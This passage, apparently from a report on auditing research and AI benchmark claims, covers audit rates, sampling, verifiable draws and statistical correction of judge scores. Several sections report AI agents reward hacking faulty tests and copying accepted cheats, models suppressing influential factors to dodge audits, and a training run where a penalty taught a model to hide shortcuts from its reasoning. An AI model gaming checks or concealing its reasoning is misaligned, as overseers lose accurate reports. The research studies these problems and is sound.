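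Das and colleagues also ask whether the auditor should wait to see how many people make each kind of report before setting the audit rates. For the case where each audit has a cost but the number of audits has no fixed limit, they prove that waiting brings no advantage if two conditions hold: no single person can noticeably change the overall mix of reports, and penalties rise by no larger a percentage than payments do. A penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed fee meets the second condition. A conference with thousands of authors might roughly meet the first, but a leaderboard with five large developers would not.

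When the number of audits is fixed, each person who lies makes lying safer for others. Suppose a venue reserves its 50 audits for papers that claim a record score, audits catch every false claim, and being caught costs 4 times what an undetected lie gains, so that honesty is the better choice above an audit rate of 20%. If 100 papers claim a record, each has a 50% chance of an audit and nobody should lie. If all 1,000 papers claim one, the chance is 5% and lying is the better choice. Either situation could persist. Das and colleagues prove that if the audit budget is too small, everyone making the top claim is stable under any audit policy. To prevent this, the budget has to exceed the number of people multiplied by the gap between the two highest payments and divided by the penalty for a false top claim. In their example, with payments of 1 and 2 and a penalty of 4, the budget has to cover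 more than a quarter of the people.

In Das and colleagues' model, larger penalties can replace audits without any drawback. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the audit rate and everyone will behave as before. But the model's auditors never accuse an honest person. Das and colleagues leave noisy audits to future work, and noise is a large part of the problem when auditing research claims.

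### Spot checks on reviewers

A venue also needs its reviewers to make an effort, since their marks are often its proxy scores. Research on peer grading deals with a close equivalent, in which students grade each other's assignments and a teaching assistant regrades some of them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive the lowest rate of spot checks that makes careful grading worthwhile:

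minimum rate = cost of effort / extra reward that a careful grader expects from a check

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, give a version for two possible grades, in which a student earns a reward only if a check finds that their grade matches the teaching assistant's. Suppose good and bad assignments are equally common, and careful students and teaching assistants each judge 90% of them correctly. A careful student matches the assistant 82% of the time, and a student who guesses matches 50% of the time. If careful grading takes effort worth 10% of the reward to the student, the assistant must check at least 0.10/0.32, or 31%, of assignments to make it worthwhile. If both always judged correctly, the minimum would be 20%. If both were right only 70% of the time, a careful student would match the assistant 58% of the time, only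 8 percentage points more than one who guesses, so careful grading wouldn't be worth the effort even if the assistant checked every assignment.

This is discouraging for venues, because experts often disagree about papers and reviewers get little reward. A careful review can take many hours, and unless reviewers stand to gain or lose something of comparable value, no rate of spot checks will make the effort worthwhile for a self-interested reviewer. Many reviewers are conscientious anyway, for reasons outside this model.

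Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other is a risky way to save checks. Gao and colleagues show that students grading essays can agree without reading them properly, by all basing their grades on something easy to see, such as length or grammatical mistakes. They compared spot checks that give unchecked students a fixed reward with spot checks that reward unchecked students for agreeing with other students. For every agreement scheme they examined that met their conditions, rewarding agreement required at least as many checks as the fixed reward. When everyone else is grading lazily, a student who grades carefully loses the reward for agreement, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as for the effort.

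The peer-grading software *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) shows how spot checks can work in a real course. The instructor decides how many assignments to check, and by default the software picks them at random. Teaching assistants can also check others that look odd. The assistant grades each chosen assignment with the same rubric as the students, then marks each student's review of it out of 10. A venue could similarly have its auditors mark the reviews of each audited paper, which would take little extra work because the auditors would already know the paper well.

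### Rare audits make outcomes more variable

The deterrence condition compares averages, but an individual author's outcome can be far from the average. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of six AI agents that each report their confidence in their own contribution. The system uses the contributions with the highest reported confidence, which gives agents a reason to exaggerate. To discourage this, the system rewards accurate reports, but it can measure accuracy only for the agents it audits. It therefore divides the audited part of each payment by the audit probability, so at an audit rate of 10% that part is ten times as large. The average payment is then the same as if every agent were audited, so an agent that cares only about averages has the same reason to be honest.

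The payments become much more variable, however. If F is the amount an agent would receive under full auditing and ε (epsilon) is the audit probability, the variance is:

E[F²]/ε − (E[F])²

If F has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, auditing 10% of reports raises the variance of payments from 1 to 19. In Zhou and colleagues' two test environments, this audit rate raised the variance to 15.4 and 30.1 times its level under full auditing. The system audited none of the six agents in just over half of the rounds. Zhou and colleagues kept the agents' reports fixed while they changed the audit rate, so the experiment measures how much payments vary but not how agents would respond to that variation.

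At an audit rate of 5%, a cheat might have a 95% chance of gaining G and a 5% chance of losing 19G, which averages to zero. Cautious people might be deterred more than that average suggests. People who judge by what happens to their colleagues might be deterred less, because they would see 19 out of 20 cheats get away with it. The loss also has a practical limit, because a venue can't take more from authors than they have. A student who plans to leave research after one publication may have little to lose from a ruined reputation, so no penalty the venue can impose would make up for a low audit rate.

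### Field experiments in Indonesia, Brazil and India

The clearest evidence on how people respond to audits comes from public spending and pollution control. Benjamin Olken's 2007 paper *Monitoring Corruption* reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Olken raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages, and officials there knew about the audits before construction began. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the roads should have cost, and compared this with what the villages reported spending. The audits reduced the share of spending that was missing by about 8 percentage points, from more than a quarter.

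The effect is large, but most of the loss remained even though an audit was certain. When q is 1, the deterrence condition can fail only if d or L is too low, meaning that the auditors had trouble proving theft or the consequences were too mild. A higher audit rate couldn't fix either problem.

In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), Zamboni and Litschig tested a smaller increase in audit risk in Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities to audit by lottery. They report that temporarily raising the annual risk by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of irregular procurement processes by about 15 points. They found no evidence of an effect on the quality of basic health services, as measured by user satisfaction. This suggests audits may change the paperwork auditors examine more readily than the quality of the service, and a venue that audits only headline numbers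 could have the same problem.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, but not how often they audited. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians check some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

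In terms of the deterrence condition, Olken's experiment and the Brazilian lottery raised q, while the Gujarat reform mainly raised d. An auditor who depends on a plant for next year's fee may report almost no violations, and if d is close to zero, auditing every plant achieves very little. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

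The Gujarat result probably applies to research better than the other two, because the conflict of interest is similar. A laboratory that chooses its own auditor, or an AI developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model, has the same power over the auditor as the plants had. The results from Indonesia and Brazil support the idea that people respond to audit risk, but they don't show what a venue would gain by moving from no audits to 5%, because both involved raising a low audit rate by at least 20 points. As with tax audits, the penalties are also likely to be heavier and the evidence clearer than in research.

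### AI agents that copy rejected cheats

Audits may also affect people who only hear about the results. A public failure might deter other authors from cheating, but it might also teach them how. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar on AI agents in 17 experiments. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

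Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Rejecting or penalising cheats only partly prevented other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared in the record with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one (34%) cheated too. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

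Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copied. Acceptance may have looked like permission, and the record supplied working code for passing a test that honest solutions failed. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the code. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came before any acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. This is a reason for a venue to audit before announcing acceptances, especially if AI agents will build on the accepted work.

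The results depend on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, each with a single faulty test.

The experiments don't test the deterrence condition, because the agents faced no penalty themselves. The recorded penalty had fallen on a teammate, and the agents had no indication of how likely the next cheat was to be audited. Human authors have careers to protect and may respond quite differently to a colleague's disgrace. But a venue that receives papers from AI agents shouldn't assume that a published list of failed audits will discourage them from cheating, particularly if the list explains how each trick worked. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying.

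## Choosing which claims to audit

A venue with money to audit 50 of its 1,000 papers has to choose which ones. It can pick them at random from the whole list or concentrate on the papers most likely to be wrong. The choice affects how many wrong claims the venue catches, how much it learns about the other 950 papers, and whether authors can avoid an audit by changing what they write.

### Random, risk-based and stratified selection

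If the venue draws papers by simple random sampling, it can publish the failure rate without adjusting for how it chose them, and auditors may find faults that nobody thought to look for. The drawback is that auditors will spend about 45 of the 50 audits on correct claims.

Suppose a quick automated check flags 100 of 1,000 papers as suspicious, perhaps because they report unusually large gains, which are often partly due to luck. Of these, 28 are wrong, compared with 72 of the 900 ordinary papers (8%). A purely risk-based audit would use all 50 checks on suspicious papers and catch 14 wrong claims on average, compared with 5 if the papers were chosen at random. The venue can also consider how much a claim matters. A suspicious paper is 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as an ordinary one, so an ordinary paper deserves an audit just as much if an error in it would do 3.5 times the damage.

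But most of the wrong claims are in ordinary papers, and a purely risk-based audit would find none of them. Its failure rate of 28% would also be a poor estimate for the venue as a whole. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified targeted tasks that models often failed, so its results are also a poor estimate for the whole benchmark.

Stratified sampling is a compromise in which the venue divides the papers into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number at random from each. This guarantees that the audit includes papers from every group, whereas a simple random draw of 50 would include two or fewer suspicious papers about one time in ten.

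### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose the venue audits 25 suspicious papers and 25 ordinary ones. On average, 7 of the suspicious papers and 2 of the ordinary ones will fail. The raw failure rate is 9 out of 50, or 18%. This is almost twice the true rate because half the audits went to a group containing only a tenth of the papers.

To correct for this, the venue weights each failure by 1 divided by the paper's inclusion probability, the chance that the paper was sampled.

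| Group | Papers | Audits | Inclusion probability | Failures | Weight | Estimated wrong papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 25 | 1/4 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 25 | 1/36 | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | | 9 | | 100 |

The weighted estimate is 100 wrong papers out of 1,000, or 10%, which is correct. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of paper i and N is the number of papers, the general formula is:

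estimated error rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/πᵢ over all failed papers

The formula works only if every paper has some chance of selection and the venue knows that chance. If an editor adds a few papers because of a tip-off or because they look odd, their chances of selection are unknown. The venue should still audit those papers if the concern is serious, but report their results separately.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate may still be imprecise. The table compares the margin of error for several ways of dividing the 50 audits, calculated with the textbook formula.

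| Suspicious papers audited | Ordinary papers audited | Wrong claims caught on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 5.0 | ±8.0 points |
| 8 | 42 | 5.6 | ±7.8 points |
| 25 | 25 | 9.0 | ±9.6 points |
| 50 | 0 | 14.0 | No overall estimate |

The equal split catches more wrong claims than a simple random draw but gives a less precise estimate, because only 25 audits represent 90% of the papers. The random draw has a margin of ±8.1 points. With the equal split, if 3 ordinary papers happened to fail instead of 2, the estimated error rate would rise from 10% to 13.6%.

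The estimate is most precise when the venue divides its audits in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Here that means 8 suspicious papers and 42 ordinary ones. The venue won't know the error rates in advance, but it could use those from its previous round.

A better warning sign reduces the conflict between catching errors and measuring how common they are. If 64 of the suspicious papers and 36 of the ordinary ones were wrong, an audit split equally between the two groups would catch 17 wrong claims on average, with a margin of error of ±7.0 points. Both figures would be better than those from a simple random draw.

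Weighting also magnifies the auditor's mistakes. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate who checks 25 ordinary papers, 23 of them correct, will wrongly fail about one. After weighting, false alarms add about 41 papers to the estimate of 100. The venue should therefore correct each group's failure rate for the auditor's error rates before combining the groups.

Within the suspicious group, the venue should still draw papers by lottery, as Estornell and colleagues recommend, with two exceptions. First, the auditor should always check a report that cannot be true. For example, no model can score exactly 71.3% on a single attempt at 100 questions marked right or wrong, so a paper that reports this score contains at least a typing error. Second, the auditor should skip any report that cannot be false. A leaderboard that computed a score itself, for instance, has no reason to audit whether it copied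 the score correctly.

### When the report decides the audit

A venue has to be careful about choosing papers to audit by warning signs that authors control. For example, authors who make many runs can pick a lucky one, so a venue might audit papers that disclose many runs. Authors will soon learn to stop disclosing them, and the venue will then audit the most candid authors and miss those who hid the same behaviour.

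Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study this problem in a setting where the truth can be measured. A language model answers a question and then reports how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer. A verifier can check only some of the factors.

In one example, a manager must choose between a younger White man who arrives on time and an older Black woman who arrives late but has more experience. The model predicts that the manager will hire the man. It then rates the importance of five factors, including the candidates' identities and the job requirements, from 0 to 1. To check a factor, the verifier replaces it several times and counts how often the answer changes. Changing the man's identity leaves the answer the same, so the true importance of identity is 0. Removing the requirement for punctuality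 changes the answer, so the true importance of the job requirements is 1.

The model loses points for each audited factor according to the squared difference between its rating and the verifier's measurement. If p is the rating, Δ is the true chance that replacing the factor changes the answer, and n is the number of replacements, the expected loss is:

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first part is the error in the model's report. The second is noise in the verifier's measurement, which lowers even an honest model's score. If each factor has a fixed chance of being audited, the model can't change how much the noise lowers its score, so it does best by reporting the truth.

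The incentives change if the verifier concentrates on the factors that the model calls important. Under what Zhang and colleagues call proportional auditing, the expected number of audits of factor j is:

k × pⱼ / (the sum of all the ratings)

where k is the total number of audits. Suppose a factor changes the answer half of the time and the verifier tries three replacements. An honest rating of 0.5 then costs the model 0.083 points on average whenever the verifier audits it. A rating of 0 costs nothing, because the verifier never checks the factor. The model can therefore gain by leaving out things that influenced it.

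Zhang and colleagues assume that the verifier does no audits if the model rates every factor at 0. They acknowledge that this makes the incentive to stay silent as clear as possible, and a real auditor would probably use the spare audits on something. The incentive also depends on noise. When a factor always changes the answer, or never does, an honest rating doesn't lower the model's score, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. This is true of every factor in the hiring example, so a model that cared only about its score would be indifferent between honesty and silence there, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as choosing silence.

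Research auditors sometimes make mistakes, so honest authors face a similar incentive. If an auditor wrongly fails 5% of correct claims and the venue audits the most striking claims, an author with a striking and correct result can make it less likely to be wrongly failed by playing it down.

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for reporting factors. Suppose the verifier pays a bonus B for each audited factor that the model rated above zero. For a factor that had no influence, the model's expected payoff from each audit is then:

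B − p²

This is positive for any rating between 0 and √B. If B is 0.25, the model gains by giving an irrelevant factor any rating below 0.5. The bonus therefore discourages the model from omitting factors but encourages it to overstate the importance of irrelevant ones. A venue that rewarded authors for the number of checkable claims in a paper might similarly receive many papers padded with extra claims.

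### The audit floor

A better remedy is an audit floor, a minimum chance of an audit that the model can't lower by changing its report. Zhang and colleagues reserve a share α (alpha) of the audits for factors chosen without looking at the ratings, and use the rest for proportional auditing. With m factors, the expected number of audits of factor j becomes:

αk/m + (1 − α) × k × pⱼ / (the sum of all the ratings)

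Even a factor rated 0 now gets αk/m audits on average. With five factors, one audit and a 10% floor, each factor has at least a 2% chance of being audited. Hiding an influential factor is then risky for the model, because if the verifier checks that factor, the model is penalized for a large error as well as the noise.

The floor has to be large enough for this risk to outweigh the noise that the model avoids by staying silent. When all factors have the same influence Δ, Zhang and colleagues' condition for honesty to beat complete silence simplifies to:

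α > (1 − Δ) / (nΔ + 1 − Δ)

If each factor changes the answer half of the time and the verifier tries three replacements, the verifier has to assign more than 25% of the audits at random. With ten replacements, about 9% is enough. More reliable audits therefore reduce the share that has to be random.

This condition compares honesty only with leaving everything out. To look for subtler distortions, Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that searches for the report with the highest expected score. They used measurements from 4,000 answers by five commercial models, each tested on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks test social bias (BBQ), school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that require several paragraphs of evidence (HotpotQA) and yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA).

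| Audit rule | Result for the simulated agent |
|---|---|
| Proportional auditing | 36.9% of factors suppressed to zero, 63.1% reported truthfully |
| Proportional auditing with a bonus | 63.1% inflated, 36.5% reported truthfully |
| Audits independent of the report | 100% reported truthfully |
| 10% audit floor | About 98% reported truthfully |

On a sample of 600 answers, two other scoring methods gave similar results. Both produced suppression under proportional auditing and 98.4% truthful reporting with a 10% floor. Changing the scoring method therefore doesn't remove the suppression, which comes from how the verifier chooses what to check.

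Zhang and colleagues also tested the five models themselves, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. They gave each model a description of the audit rule and a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one and one that rated every factor at 0. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional auditing and the truthful report when audits didn't depend on what was reported. Without those rewards listed, the models had to work out the best report from the description, and they adapted to the audit rule much less.

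The first result is better evidence that the models can follow a table of payoffs than that they would look for ways to avoid an audit, because the instructions told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown. In the second version, the description of proportional auditing mentioned that the verifier would almost never check factors rated 0, but the models often failed to use this. When they played repeated rounds and saw their scores, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, more clearly in the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of a tendency and do not claim that the models reached the best strategy.

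Models can also omit things without doing so strategically. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer changed when the verifier altered any of ten paragraphs, but the model had reported only one as important. Zhang and colleagues describe this as mistaken introspection. An audit floor also helps here because it gives the verifier a chance to find an omission whatever its cause.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

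Training can make a model respond to an incentive even if the model never works out that the incentive exists. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

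Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so it discussed shortcuts much less openly. But solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

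In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, though the runs were small. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

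In both cases, leaving something out helped the model, but for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues' models could lower their chance of an audit by giving a factor a low rating, though if the verifier did check that factor, it would find the factor's true influence. In Google's run, the penalty depended on the reasoning itself, so a model that didn't mention a shortcut could avoid the penalty even if the grader read every word.

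An audit floor would therefore work for Zhang and colleagues' problem, but reading a larger random sample of the reasoning wouldn't have fixed Google's, because the grader needed other evidence of shortcuts, such as the submitted code. A venue can repeat Google's mistake by marking papers down for admitting to failed experiments or dropped data. It would do better to treat what authors disclose as information, and to penalise them when an audit finds something important that they left out.

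### A draw that others can check

Outsiders may not trust even a well-designed lottery if they can't check the draw. A venue that draws its sample in private could draw again if the first sample included a famous author or looked likely to give an embarrassing error rate. To rule this out, the venue has to fix the list of claims before the draw, use a random number that nobody can predict or control, and publish enough for others to repeat the selection.

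*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system called NoCherry that does this even when most of the data has to stay secret. The paper's main example is a private AI benchmark. Its owner wants to show that the questions are good, but publishing them all would let developers train on them. The owner could publish a sample, but readers would not know whether the owner had picked only the best questions.

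NoCherry works as follows:

1. The owner computes a digital fingerprint of each question, combined with a secret random value. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the question, but the owner can't change the question later without changing the fingerprint.
2. The owner signs the list of fingerprints and registers it with several independent servers.
3. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon produces the number that determines the sample. The beacon is a network of organisations that jointly publish a new random number every three seconds. No one can predict the number unless enough of them collude.
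4. Each server signs a receipt showing when it received the list and which questions the number selected.
5. The owner reveals the selected questions and their secret values. Anyone can then check them against the fingerprints and repeat the selection. If the owner fails to reveal a selected question, the audit fails.

The selection is fair as long as the beacon is secure and at least one of the required servers is honest. A server must reject any late list, because otherwise the owner could wait for the random number and then arrange the list to suit it.

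The owner could still try to register several versions of the list, for example by changing the order of the questions, and publish only the most flattering draw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are bad and the system selects 100. One draw misses all the bad questions about 35% of the time. With five secret draws, the owner has an 88% chance of getting at least one that misses them all.

To prevent this, the auditor and owner agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The owner might also abandon a bad draw and blame a server failure, so the auditor checks directly with the servers what they registered. These rules can make an honest owner fail the audit when a server really does fail. In one set of 70 trials, registration succeeded at all three servers only 39 times. Those trials used a public source that often lagged behind the beacon's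 schedule.

NoCherry can select an exact number of items or give each item an independent chance of selection. A venue with a fixed budget should choose an exact number. If it gave each of 1,000 papers an independent 5% chance, it would average 50 audits but often have fewer than 45 or more than 55.

Karamuk and colleagues state that the system can't prove the list is complete, so an owner who leaves the worst questions off can still pass. This is less of a problem for a venue, because its accepted papers are public and anyone can compare them with the list. The venue could publish the list, the groups and the number of audits in each group, then name a future beacon number that will determine the draw.

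Fingerprints are more useful for the logs and raw data behind the papers, which are usually private. If authors submit fingerprints of their logs with their papers, they can't rewrite the logs after learning that they face an audit. They could still fabricate the logs before submitting, and the audit would have to detect that.

### Dividing the budget

The venue can now decide how many audits to assign at random and how many to target. An author who learns to avoid the warning signs faces only the random part, so that part has to be large enough to deter cheating by itself. Using the deterrence condition from earlier, with gain G, loss L and sensitivity d, the rule for N papers is:

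random audits = N × G / (d(G + L))

If the venue needs more random audits than this to estimate its error rate precisely, it should use the larger number. It can use any remaining audits on suspicious or important papers, again choosing among them by lottery.

Suppose audits catch every false claim and the loss is 49 times the gain. The venue then needs to audit 20 papers drawn at random from the full list, which leaves 30 audits for suspicious papers that the first draw missed. A suspicious paper has a 32% chance of being audited overall, and an ordinary one has a 2% chance. The venue would catch about 10 wrong claims on average, twice as many as with a simple random draw, and would still deter authors who know how to make their papers look ordinary. The estimate would be less precise, with a margin of about ±11 points.

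If the loss is only 19 times the gain, the random part takes all 50 audits and leaves none for targeted checks. If the loss is smaller still, the venue can't deter every author however it divides the budget, and it may do better to use the audits mainly to measure and catch errors.

The 10% floor that worked for Zhang and colleagues' simulated agent would be much too small here. With only 5 random audits, each paper would have a 0.5% chance of being picked, so the loss from being caught would have to be 199 times the gain from hiding a problem to deter an author. That gain may be a publication, which is a bigger reward than the small amount of noise the agent avoided by hiding a factor.

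The random audits also show whether the warning signs predict failure. If papers with warning signs consistently fail no more often than randomly chosen ones, the venue should look for better signs or choose all its audits at random.

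## Using the audited sample to correct all the scores

After its audits, a venue has a few reliable results and a proxy score for every claim. The audits give an unbiased but rough estimate of the error rate. An estimate from the proxy scores is more precise but may be badly wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem with AI judges, which can grade every answer while people grade only a few. If the judge is good enough, combining its grades with the human grades gives a better estimate than either set alone.

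### The difference estimator

Suppose an AI judge marks each of N answers as right (1) or wrong (0), and people audit n of them at random. The combined estimate of the share that are right is:

estimate = judge's average on all N answers + average of (audit result − judge's mark) on the n audited answers

The second part measures how far off the judge is on average, so adding it removes the judge's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the approximate variance:

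variance ≈ Var(audit result − judge's mark) / n + Var(judge's mark) / N

When N is large, the second term is tiny. Precision then depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on how large they are. If a judge scored every essay exactly half a point too high, one audit would be enough to correct all the scores.

For example, suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People audit 200 at random and find that the judge wrongly passed 24 (12%) and wrongly failed 4 (2%). If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the audit result minus the judge's mark is −1 for the 24, +1 for the 4 and 0 for the rest, which averages −0.10. Adding this to the judge's 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 70%.

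The variance of these differences is their average square minus the square of their average, or 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The standard error is √(0.13/200 + 0.16/10,000), or about 2.6 percentage points. With the audits alone, it would be √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, and getting it down to 2.6 would take about 315 audits.

The judge's scores show whether the randomly chosen answers were easier or harder than usual. If they happened to be easier, the judge might pass 84% of them instead of 80%. With the same 28 mistakes, the estimate from the audits alone would be that 74% of all answers are right, but the combined estimate would still be 70%.

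Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1970s and call it the difference estimator. It is also the basis of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues extended to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They acknowledge the older estimator, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas for an average are identical. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score applies to a whole query.

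The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes, provided that the judge's marks don't depend on which answers people audited. A team breaks this condition if it uses the audited answers to improve its judge's instructions. The judge will probably do better on those answers than on the rest, so the correction will be too small. The team can avoid this by using one part of the audited sample to improve the judge and another to measure its errors.

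If some answers were more likely to be audited than others, each difference needs the same kind of weight as in a stratified audit. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses a weighted version of this correction to combine a survey with AI predictions for a much larger list of people.

### How much a judge is worth

The difference estimator improves on the audits alone only if the differences vary less than the audit results do. This condition is hard to meet when most claims are right. At a venue where 10% of claims are wrong, the audit results have a variance of 0.09. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of claims and wrongly fails another 5% is right 90% of the time, but its differences from the audit results have a variance of 0.10, so the venue would get a slightly better estimate from the audits alone.

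Using the flags from the previous section's quick check as verdicts in the difference estimator would reduce precision more. The check flagged 100 of 1,000 papers, including 72 correct papers, and missed 72 wrong ones, so the differences have a variance of 0.144. An estimate from 50 audits would then be about as precise as one from 31 audits without the flags.

A tuned version of the estimator avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight:

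estimate = average audit result + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on audited answers)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is roughly the covariance of the judge's marks and the audit results, divided by the variance of the judge's marks. When N is large, this value reduces the estimate's variance to about 1 − R² times the variance from audits alone, where R² is the squared correlation between marks and audit results.

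For the quick check, the best λ is 0.2 and R² is 0.04, so 50 audits would be worth about 52. For the judge that passed 80% of answers, λ is 0.75 and R² is 0.43, and 200 audits would be worth about 345 instead of 315. In practice a team has to estimate λ from the audits, which adds some error when there are few.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan a study. Suppose n* human reviews would give the desired precision without an AI judge. If the judge rates N items, Kim's variance formula can be solved for the number of human reviews still needed:

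n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 AI ratings reduce the number of human reviews needed to 65. More AI ratings can't reduce that number below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is 0, AI ratings don't reduce the number of human reviews needed, no matter how many items the judge rates.

Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the audit will be less precise than planned. If the true value were 0.5 instead of 0.7, those 65 reviews would be equivalent to only about 126. Kim also shows that researchers can get by with fewer reviews if they check more of the items on which the judge is unreliable. This saves up to 12.9% of reviews when R² is 0.8 for one type of item and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

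The Rogan–Gladen correction, described earlier for auditors' mistakes, can also correct a judge's scores, but it can require more human labels than checking answers directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on two benchmarks, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each. They calculated whether using human labels to estimate the judge's error rates would take fewer labels than checking answers directly. It would for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

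Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate.

These counts don't apply to the difference estimator. With that estimator, the judge in the worked example makes 200 audits worth about 315, but by Choi and colleagues' formula the same judge would save no labels. The results differ because their method uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates, while the difference estimator also uses them to estimate the share of right answers directly.

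### Choosing audits as the results come in

A random audit spends some of its human labels on items where the judge's mark already makes the answer nearly certain. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, try to spend them where they are more informative. Their method handles a stream of items as follows:

1. Several AI judges score each new item.
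2. The method audits at random until it has about 30 human labels. It then uses them to predict how uncertain the human label is for each new item.
3. It sets the chance of an audit in proportion to that uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. Every item keeps some minimum chance.
4. It weights the human labels for their different chances of selection, combines them with the judges' scores, and updates a confidence interval.

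The interval is a confidence sequence, so a team can stop at any time.

Gao, Hu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated items whose true average was 50%. The table gives the full width of 95% intervals, in percentage points, for teams that look at the results only once. The audits-only column uses the textbook formula.

| Share audited | Audits alone | AI judges and random audits | AI judges and adaptive audits |
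|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 15% | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Most of the gain comes from using the judges at all. Choosing the audits adaptively adds a little more.

Allowing an audit to stop at any time widens the interval by much more than adaptive auditing narrows it. With 20% audited, the stop-at-any-time interval was 5.4 points wide at the end of the simulation, compared with 3.4 in the table. Gao, Hu and colleagues report that their stop-at-any-time intervals also remained valid at audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and needed fewer human labels than the alternatives at each rate. The relative reduction in labels was larger at the lower rates.

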